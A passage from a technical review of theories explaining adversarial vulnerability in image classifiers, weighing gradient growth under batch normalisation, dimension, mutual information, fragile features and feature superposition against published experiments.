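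Network B resembles the adversarially trained networks of Kumari and colleagues, in which the estimated Lipschitz constant fell for the whole network but not consistently for the back parts. The inequality allows this, since a small $L_f$ is compatible with a steep back part at any layer, but doesn't predict it.

The same reasoning shows that matching the budgets largely settles the comparison between the input and a hidden layer in advance. Suppose an attack on the image succeeds and moves the representation by a certain distance. A direct attacker allowed to move it that far can make exactly the same change, and the back part then gives the same wrong answer. If the experimenter matches the budget image by image, a perfect direct attack succeeds at least as often as the image attack that set the budget. Kumari's team averaged the movement over images and didn't state the constant of proportionality,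 so the guarantee isn't exact for their experiment. The argument still makes their finding that hidden layers are weaker than the input much less surprising, but it doesn't apply to the differences they found between hidden layers.

### Gradient growth under batch normalisation

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, make a more specific prediction. They studied very wide, fully connected networks with random weights, in which the inputs to each unit behave like Gaussian variables. With BN, the gradient grows exponentially on its way from the output back to the input. For ReLU networks and large batches, its squared length grows at each layer by a factor of

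$$\frac{\pi}{\pi - 1} \approx 1.467.$$

A short calculation gives the same factor. If a unit's input is a standard Gaussian, the variance after ReLU is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341$. BN restores the variance to 1, which multiplies the squared size of any small change by $1/0.341 \approx 2.93$. But ReLU blocks the change in half of the units, which halves its squared size. The net factor is $2.93/2 \approx 1.467$. In a network without nonlinearities, the factor for a batch of $B$ examples is $(B-2)/(B-3)$, which approaches 1 as the batch grows.

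The gradient's length therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.467} \approx 1.21$ per layer, or about 46-fold over 20 layers. BN gives every layer's activations the same spread, so if the layers are equally wide, the absolute and relative budget rules agree. To a first approximation, a direct attacker would need a perturbation 46 times as large at layer 20 as at the start. The theory predicts that vulnerability to direct attacks falls with depth.

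This matches the direction of Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet152, where attacks succeeded less often at each later block. It is the opposite of what Kumari's team found through most of their networks. It also does not support the idea that deep BN layers are the weakest, although Ghose and colleagues based that claim on input attacks without labels and on the geometry of the representations, not on gradients.

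The theory is accurate for networks at the start of training. Paik and Choi (2023), in *The Disharmony between BN and ReLU Causes Gradient Explosion*, measured a factor of about 1.21 per layer in plain networks with BN. The factor was lower with residual connections and with smoother variants of ReLU, and they saw no such growth in networks without BN, including transformers. The theory also predicts how deep a trainable network can be. Yang and colleagues use a limit of 16 times the number of layers over which the squared gradient grows by a factor of $e$, which gives $16/\ln 1.467 \approx 42$ layers. This is close to the depth at which Galloway's MNIST networks levelled off, roughly 40 layers.

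Attackers face trained networks, however, and gradients change quickly once training begins. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients at different layers of moderately deep networks evened out after a single training step. This doesn't necessarily make the network safer, because part of the change is only a change of scale. BN cancels the scale of the weights that feed it. If training makes those weights ten times as large, the gradient with respect to the values entering the BN layer becomes a tenth as long, but an attack on the image remains just as effective.

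Correlations between units are a better reason to expect less growth after training. The factor of 1.467 applies when the units vary independently. Paik and Choi show that if the units are perfectly correlated, the factor in a very wide network is $\pi/(\pi+1) \approx 0.76$. The gradient would then shrink to about 6% of its length over 20 layers instead of growing 46-fold. Trained networks lie in between. In the later layers of a trained ResNet-18, for example, Ghose and colleagues measured average absolute correlations of 0.19 to 0.41.

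Gradient growth also can't explain some of the main measurements. In the MNIST experiment in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, a single BN layer reduced accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 8.6%. A gradient 1.21 times as long has about the same effect as raising the attack budget from 0.1 to 0.12, which seems far too little to cause such a drop. Benz and colleagues found that LN lowered robustness in all seven of their comparisons, even though Paik and Choi saw no gradient growth in transformers that use LN.

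Galloway and colleagues draw on another result from the same theory. During training, BN makes each image's representation depend on the rest of the batch, so two almost identical batches become less and less alike as they pass through a deep network. They argue that this loss of information reduces robustness. But when BN uses stored averages at test time, the other images have no influence, so the effect could harm robustness only through the weights that the network learns.

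### The number of dimensions

If the gradient at a layer has $n$ entries and an $\ell_2$ length of $G$, an $\ell_\infty$ attack can change the margin by up to

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla m\|_1 \le \epsilon\,\sqrt{n}\,G,$$

with equality when all the entries are equally large. If $G$ stays the same, damage can therefore grow with the square root of the layer's size. Goodfellow's argument gives growth in proportion to $n$, because it holds the average weight constant. The usual starting weights get smaller as the number of inputs increases, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this to predict that vulnerability grows with the square root of the input dimension.

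Galloway and colleagues replied that there is no inherent link. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST digits enlarged from a width of 28 pixels to 56, 84 and 112, and attacked it using FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.1. The table compares the loss under attack at each larger size with the loss under attack at the original size.

| Image width | Predicted growth in damage | Loss under attack, no weight decay | Loss under attack, weight decay |
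|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 2 times | 2.4 times | 1.01 times |
| 84 | 3 times | 4.2 times | 1.06 times |
| 112 | 4 times | 6.0 times | 1.04 times |

Weight decay removed the trend almost completely, and clean accuracy fell by at most slightly over 1%. The penalty increased with image size, from 0.01 to 0.05, so the experiment shows that the right training can cancel the effect of dimension, but not that the effect is absent when the training settings stay the same.

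Enlarging a digit only copies its pixels, which suggests why this works. At 56 pixels per side, each original pixel becomes four identical ones. If the classifier gives each copy a quarter of the original weight $w$, an attacker who changes all four by $\epsilon$ shifts the score by $4 \times \frac{w}{4} \times \epsilon = w\epsilon$, the same as in the original image. But random starting weights differ between copies. These differences cancel out on clean images, while an attacker can change each copy in whichever direction increases the error. In a linear classifier, identical pixels receive identical updates, so training never removes the differences without weight decay, which gradually erases them. Higher-resolution photographs contain new detail as well as more pixels, so the result may not carry over to them.

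Weight decay matters more here than the absence of batch normalization (BN). In the team's small nonlinear networks, the dependence on image size remained without BN, but weight decay nearly eliminated it, even with BN.

By this argument, larger hidden layers should be easier to attack. Size alone is a poor predictor, however, since both Zhang and colleagues and Kumari's team found larger representations that were harder to attack than smaller ones in the same network. The gradient's length must therefore vary enough between layers to outweigh the effect of size.

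Dimension is more useful for predicting the effect of resizing a single layer, as with the bottlenecks in split networks. Fort's scaling law for language models also fits an explanation based on dimension.

### Information

Zhang and colleagues explain their results with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the correct label, $X$ the image and $T$ a hidden representation. Processing can't create information about the label, so $I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;T)$. They define distortion as the information about the label that the representation fails to capture:

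$$I(X;Y \mid T) = I(X;Y) - I(Y;T).$$

An attack on the image turns $X$ into $X_{\text{adv}}$, which the front part turns into $T'$. A direct attack replaces $T$ with $T_{\text{adv}}$. The argument assumes that both cause the same distortion:

$$I(X_{\text{adv}};Y) - I(Y;T') = I(X;Y) - I(Y;T_{\text{adv}}).$$

Altering the image can't add information about the label either, so $I(X;Y) \ge I(X_{\text{adv}};Y)$. It follows that $I(Y;T_{\text{adv}}) \ge I(Y;T')$, so the directly attacked representation $T_{\text{adv}}$ retains at least as much information about the label as $T'$ does.

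The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. The distortion on the left side of the equation includes only the information the front part loses after the attacker has altered the image, not what the alteration itself destroyed. Suppose the clean image carries 3 bits about the label, the attacked image carries 2.5, and the front part loses another bit, which leaves 1.5. The distortion is then 1 bit, so the direct attacker may reduce the representation only to 2 bits. If the distortion included the whole loss of 1.5 bits, the direct attacker could also reduce the representation to 1.5 bits, and the hidden layer would have no advantage.

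The experiments also don't test the argument, because the team used the same $\epsilon$ for every layer rather than the same information distortion. Rescaling a layer's activations changes the effect of a given $\epsilon$ but not the mutual information, so the argument can't predict which layer is safer at a given $\epsilon$.

High mutual information also does not guarantee correct answers. If an attack made a classifier call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, anyone who knew about the swap could still recover every true label from its answers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed a related effect in real networks, where probes could still read the right class from layers even though the network went on to output the wrong one.

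A second part of the theory concerns the size of the representation. It uses a bound on how far the information that a network learns from $n$ training examples can fall short of the ideal $I^*$:

$$|I^*(Y;T) - I(Y;T)| \le O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{T}|\,|\mathcal{Y}|}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of states the representation can take and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues infer that a smaller representation is more robust until it becomes too small to hold the information needed. This fits their result that a 12-channel bottleneck helped and that narrowing it to three channels made some attacks more successful.

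However, the bound is too weak to explain the result or rule anything out. Even 100 units with two possible values each have about $10^{30}$ states, whereas the label of an ImageNet photograph carries at most about 10 bits. The team also treats a 21-fold reduction in the number of units as a 21-fold reduction in the bound, but the number of states changes exponentially with the number of units. The linear estimate for small perturbations predicts the benefit of a bottleneck more directly.

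### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because the data contain patterns that predict the label but that small changes can reverse. With two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $\phi(x)$ is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)] > 0,$$

and robust if it remains useful after the worst small change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

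If a feature averages 0.1 for one class and $-0.1$ for the other, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5, the feature is useful but fragile, and ordinary training still rewards the network for using it.

Ilyas's team altered images so that a network misclassified them, labeled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned, and trained a new network on them. The new network learned to classify ordinary images correctly. The labels looked wrong to people, so the new network must have learned from the patterns that the attack had added. This is good evidence that some adversarial perturbations contain real features of the data.

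Benz and colleagues suggest that BN helps networks learn fragile features, which would explain why BN raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness in all their pairs. This doesn't easily explain why LN made ResNet-50 less robust on ImageNet without making it more accurate. Adversarial images made on BN networks also transferred worse, though one might expect them to transfer especially well, since other networks can learn the same features from the data.

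The hypothesis does not predict which layer is weakest, because a fragile pattern enters with the image and any layer could remove it or pass it on. Coppola and Lee's finding that three first-layer channels carried most of an attack's damage fits the hypothesis, but a few steep channels would produce the same result whether or not they detected anything useful.

### Features that share directions

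A newer explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i.$$

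The sum, called interference, is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects add up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small linear networks that compress evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ numbers. If $E$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the directions from which the network reads the scores of classes $a$ and $b$, the best $\ell_2$ attack for turning $a$ into $b$ is

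$$\delta^* \propto E^\top(w_b - w_a).$$

They give an example with three classes and a hidden representation of two numbers. Class 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$ and class 2 has $(0, 1)$, so an attacker who wants class 2 to beat class 1 pushes the representation along $(-1, 1)$. If class 3 has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, changing the evidence for it doesn't help. But if its direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, reducing the evidence for class 3 is the most effective change, even though class 3 has nothing to do with the other two.

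Attacks found by PGD closely matched the formula, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network and holds whether or not the directions overlap. Stronger evidence comes from a control with as many hidden numbers as classes, where the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the true class. With two hidden numbers, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Some of this fall may occur because the gap between the two strongest classes also tends to shrink as the number of classes grows.

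The evidence from vision transformers is less favourable. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a bottleneck before the class scores of a CIFAR-10 model and measured the average overlap between class directions.

| Bottleneck width | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

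Overlap predicted which other classes an attack disturbed. The correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89 at a width of 2 and 0.16 at a width of 10. But reducing the overlap fivefold barely changed accuracy under attack. Among images that the network originally classified correctly, attacks succeeded on about 80% at a width of 2 and 85% at a width of 10. The team takes the nearly constant accuracy as evidence that low capacity isn't the cause of the vulnerability. It counts equally against the idea that overlap in the last layer is the cause. Superposition in that layer seems to influence which other classes an attack disturbs, but not to determine whether the attack succeeds.

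The explanation also conflicts with other findings about width and regularisation. It predicts that squeezing many features into a narrow layer makes a network more fragile, while the dimension argument predicts that a narrow layer is harder to attack directly. Both effects could be present in Zhang and colleagues' bottlenecks. Under adversarial training, however, narrowing the last stage of a WideResNet made the network more robust to input attacks. Stevinson and colleagues warn that weight decay can increase vulnerability by compressing representations into fewer dimensions. But they measured its effect on the pattern of attacks, not on accuracy, and weight decay made attacks much less successful in Galloway's MNIST networks.

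Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 units, vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, and adversarial training reduced that number. They also expect the damage to build up with depth, since an attacker can exploit interference at every layer. To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of ResNet18 and counted the active features in 100,000 images.

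| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| First group of blocks | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Second group | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Third group | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Fourth group | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Under PGD, the increase grew from 12% at the first convolution to 179% in the fourth group. This fits their account, but there is a simpler explanation. Siddiqui and Breuel found that attacked activations hardly overlap with clean ones late in a ResNet-50, and an autoencoder trained on clean activations may need many more features to describe abnormal ones. FGSM is usually a powerful attack on networks without adversarial training, but it had almost no effect on the count in the fourth group, so an attack may not need to activate many extra features there. The counts also don't measure how large a direct perturbation each layer would withstand.

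Testing the theory in trained networks is hard because their true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of more robust ResNet18s more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, contrasts this result with work by Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over an autoencoder's units. By that measure, adversarial training can increase the number of features, particularly when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that how often they do so in deep networks remains unclear.
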